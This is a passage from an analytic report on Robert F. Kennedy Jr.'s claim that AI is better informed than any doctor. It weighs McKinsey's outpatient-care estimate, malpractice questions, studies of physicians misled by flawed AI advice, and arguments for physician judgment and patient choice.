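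A week after the summit, the Associated Press published a different criticism of Kennedy, who had also told the audience that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" and that officials would never again be able to dominate them by telling them to trust the experts. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, the physician who co-wrote the JAMA article in favor of autonomous AI, replied that Kennedy "obviously doesn't understand how AI works". He argued that AI draws on the medical literature and case studies, so a patient who consults it is getting medical expertise.

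Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for Kennedy's department, replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology. She said Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their health data, compare it with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors", which is much milder than what Kennedy said on stage.

### Who used the estimate

Landi's article of 2 October is the only documented use of the 16% to 22% estimate in connection with the dispute. No source found shows Kennedy, his department, OpenAI or any of the six groups citing it.

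Landi's article has two one-line summaries, one quoting Kennedy and the other giving McKinsey's estimate. They were presumably paired to give readers context, since both stories were about AI in medicine and came out that week. But someone who saw only the headline about Kennedy and the summary about McKinsey could easily take the estimate as evidence for his side. Nobody in the dispute is on record as making that argument.

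### The case for an AI second opinion

Kennedy's point about time is a good one, because reading a thousand pages in six minutes leaves about a third of a second per page. At a more realistic minute per page, the doctor would need almost 17 hours. If a patient had a bad reaction to an antibiotic in 2014 and only one old hospital letter mentions it, a model that searches the whole record is more likely to find it than a doctor who has just opened the file. Kennedy was also proposing AI as a second opinion, so the patient would still have the doctor's opinion.

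His argument doesn't justify saying "any doctor in the country", because it compares AI with a doctor who hasn't read the record. A kidney specialist who has treated the same patient for ten years wrote part of that record and remembers things that nobody wrote down. The argument also equally supports giving the AI to doctors, because the hurried doctor would know about the antibiotic too once she had read an accurate summary.

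Patients who consult AI alone may also leave out information it needs for a correct diagnosis. Perrone reports that when researchers watched people use chatbots in real time, the users often did this, and the chatbots often mixed good advice with bad. Kennedy's department wants Americans to have their full medical records on their phones. The records would fill in some of the missing information, but not a new symptom that the patient doesn't think to mention.

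Hilliard added that AI would help doctors work faster and give them more time for patients. Doctors disagree about that, and Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) describes an industry conference where they argued partly about how insurers pay for care. If AI saves a doctor 20 minutes in half a day, as scribes did in the Stanford study, she can spend them on the patients she already has or see three more for six minutes each. A clinic paid per visit has a reason to prefer that she see more patients. That could still help patients waiting for an appointment, but it would not make Kennedy's six-minute visit any longer.

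### AI as a check on experts

Emanuel's criticism is strongest against the idea that AI would free patients from medical experts. Suppose a doctor and a model each get 10 of every 100 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1 case, and the model could catch 9 of the doctor's 10 mistakes. But if half of the mistakes come from errors in the medical literature that both rely on, both will be wrong in at least 5 cases, and the model can catch at most 5 of the doctor's mistakes.

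A model is therefore useful for checking one doctor's oversight or out-of-date training, but it is a much weaker check on the profession as a whole. Robert Wachter, a physician and expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar point to the Associated Press. He agrees with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expects it to strengthen mainstream recommendations more than the contrarian views Kennedy often favors.

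Emanuel also said that Kennedy wants AI to repeat Kennedy's views, which good AI won't do. Other AI might, because developers decide what a model learns from and how it answers. Defend Public Health cites Paul Offit, a pediatrics professor in Philadelphia, who found that the White House's AI platform, America.gov, gives false and biased information about vaccines. If he is right, at least one AI platform is less well informed about vaccines than an ordinary family doctor, so it makes little sense to rank AI against doctors without naming the model.

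Emanuel and Kennedy broadly agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether it is an alternative to medical expertise or a product of it. In his JAMA article, Emanuel favors AI working alone on some tasks, while Kennedy asked only for a second opinion. According to Littrell, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies behind the article were simulations.

### Whether doctors who skip AI commit malpractice

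Malpractice law generally requires a doctor to give the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given. Millon's remark would be true today only if competent doctors already routinely consulted AI before diagnosing or prescribing. Many doctors use AI, and Vaidya reports that their uses include making clinical decisions. But a doctor can use AI every day to look up studies without checking each prescription with it, so the remark is premature as a description of the law.

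Doctors can also face legal risk for following AI. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in a February podcast that if a doctor follows an AI recommendation that departs from the standard of care and the patient is harmed, the doctor has violated the standard. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gains no legal protection for next time. Anderson expects this imbalance to slow adoption. But he thinks AI will eventually become the standard of care, at different times in different places, so Altman and Millon may have been early.

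The remark also assumes that checking with AI improves a medical decision. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two studies in which flawed advice made doctors perform worse. In a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six written cases. Half could consult accurate AI suggestions throughout and averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other half could consult suggestions that contained planted errors in three cases and averaged 73.3%.

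The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the physicians lost about 23 points on each of those. Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

The other study, of 457 American clinicians, did have such a comparison. Their accuracy on cases of acute respiratory failure fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on did little to help.

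Whether a doctor should consult AI therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose sound advice raises her accuracy by 3 points and flawed advice lowers it by 11.3. Consulting AI then helps on average as long as less than about 21% of its advice is flawed. Current models probably meet that condition on many routine questions, so it is sensible to consult them. But that doesn't make it negligent to decide without them, especially in unusual cases where their error rate is higher.

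The same two studies also raise doubts about the physician groups' position. In June, the AMA adopted policies that keep AI under physicians' oversight, and Whyte called for that oversight to be "meaningful" (Physicians Practice, 2026). If trained physicians often fail to notice a planted error, a doctor's approval protects patients less than the AMA assumes.

OpenAI would benefit from a duty to consult AI, since every US doctor would then need a product like the ones it sells. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000 and in many cases received speaking slots. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who recently served on a federal panel under Kennedy, called the arrangement "classic pay-to-play". Tony Lyons, who runs the group that organized the summit, defended the sponsorships as a way to build the largest possible movement and get things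 done. The physician groups also have a stake, because their members earn their living from work that AI might take over.

### The case for physician judgment

In their statement, the six groups wrote that physicians evaluate patients in context, ask questions, "exercise professional judgment and take responsibility for the care they provide". In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) describes a patient with abdominal pain and constipation whom she saw as a medical student. Chida concluded that the patient probably had irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions, noticed that the patient was looking at the floor, and gently asked what she was thinking. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and the patient was afraid that she had it too.

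The supervisor also thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely explanation, so he and the student would have received the same score on a test of diagnosis. But he spent the next 15 minutes on the patient's fear and on what her sister's illness meant for her own cancer screening, which greater medical knowledge would not have led anyone to do.

AI might still have helped her. A model that routinely asks about cancer in the family would have learned about her sister, and some patients may confide more easily in a machine. The supervisor had also known her for a long time and had 15 minutes to spare. A doctor in Kennedy's six-minute visit might have missed her fear, as the student did.

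Wachter also argues that physicians bring more to a visit than a diagnosis and a choice of treatment. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he writes that Emanuel and his co-authors neglect these other contributions and the likelihood that patients will still value them as AI improves. But he concedes that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the medical problem, which many doctors had assumed only people could do. He also acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about how large the remaining human part of medicine is.

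The groups' complaint about trust is weaker as a reply to Kennedy. A claim can undermine patients' trust in doctors and still be true, and if AI were better informed, patients would benefit from knowing it. The complaint is stronger if the claim is exaggerated, as "any doctor in the country" almost certainly is, because some patients may then ignore good advice. Defend Public Health adds that patients who distrust their doctors find it harder to talk openly with them, which would deprive both the doctor and the AI of information.

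The groups also criticized anyone who suggests that "AI should replace physician expertise". Kennedy didn't suggest this in his remarks about second opinions. The criticism fits Emanuel's article better, although he limited his prediction to certain tasks.

### What the estimate can and cannot settle

Kennedy claimed that AI is better informed than every doctor, while McKinsey estimated how much outpatient care AI can perform. A nurse practitioner might take on a fifth of a cardiologist's appointments, mostly routine follow-ups, without knowing more cardiology than the cardiologist. A complete and accurate medical library would contain more information than any doctor has, but it couldn't treat patients. So even if McKinsey's estimate is exactly right, it doesn't support Kennedy's claim, and an estimate of 2% wouldn't refute that claim.

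The estimate is also compatible with most of the groups' case. If AI can perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care, it still can't perform the other 78% to 84%, or the hospital care that the estimate excludes. But the groups can't conclude that 78% to 84% of outpatient care needs a physician's judgment. Depending on what McKinsey counted, the remainder could include vaccinations, blood draws and front-desk work, which need a person but not a physician.

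The estimate does weaken any claim that AI can only assist. The joint statement's title uses the AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence", which describes AI in an assistive role, according to Health Data Management's *AMA looks to influence the discussion on AI capabilities*. The American College of Physicians took the same position in 2024, recommending that AI be limited to a supportive role in clinical decisions (Medical Xpress, 2024). The estimate doesn't contradict that recommendation, which concerns how clinicians should use AI rather than what AI can do. But Whyte's statement in June that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" is a claim about ability, so evidence of what AI can do could disprove it.

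How much the estimate weakens the physician groups' position depends on what McKinsey meant by "perform". If a clinician checks everything the AI does, the AI is assisting, and the groups can accept the whole 16% to 22% without changing their position. If McKinsey meant care that nobody checks, the estimate contradicts the view that AI can only assist. Autonomous eye screening is already a small exception to that view, and on this reading the exceptions would add up to about a fifth of outpatient care.

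Defenders of Whyte's position could reply that routine work such as renewing a prescription never involved much judgment. This is reasonable for some tasks, but the argument becomes circular if people stop calling a task judgment as soon as AI can do it, because then no evidence could show that AI had replaced any judgment. The AMA has tried to distinguish more firmly between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine in a press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* (AMA). Utah's regulators have already made that distinction less clear by treating Doctronic's renewals as clinical judgment.

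### Who should decide

Knowing more or performing better doesn't settle who should make a decision. Suppose a woman with back pain learns that an operation has a 70% chance of relieving it and a 5% chance of a serious complication. Estimating those percentages takes knowledge, and AI may well do it better than her surgeon. AI may also be able to perform tasks such as explaining the options and arranging the referral. But she looks after a disabled husband and can't spend six weeks recovering, so she may reasonably refuse an operation that another patient with identical scans would accept.

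Weinstein (2026), a surgeon and former hospital executive, argues in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* that AI can calculate probabilities but can't determine what they mean to a particular patient, because it lacks information about her goals, fears and obligations. A doctor has to get this information by asking the patient, and a chatbot can get it the same way. Weinstein's argument therefore better supports leaving the choice to the patient than preferring a doctor's advice to a model's. Kennedy and his critics are closer on the patient's role than they sounded, since Hilliard also described patients making decisions with their doctors.

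Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue in the Annals of Internal Medicine that clinicians must remain responsible for the results of care even though AI increasingly matches or surpasses them at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they believe AI can't take on the duties of accepting risk and answering for the outcome, however accurate it becomes. Their argument doesn't depend on doctors knowing more than AI, so neither Kennedy's claim nor a much higher estimate from McKinsey would refute it.

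The law could make a company responsible instead, and Doctronic says it already carries malpractice insurance for its AI. An insurer can compensate a patient after a mistake, but it can't weigh the risk with her beforehand or explain afterwards what went wrong. How much those conversations matter is partly up to patients. A Gallup poll in November found that providers underestimate how willing patients are to let AI make clinical decisions, but that patients' comfort with this depends on having a human oversee the AI (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). A clinic might therefore keep a doctor involved in care that AI could perform alone because its patients want one.
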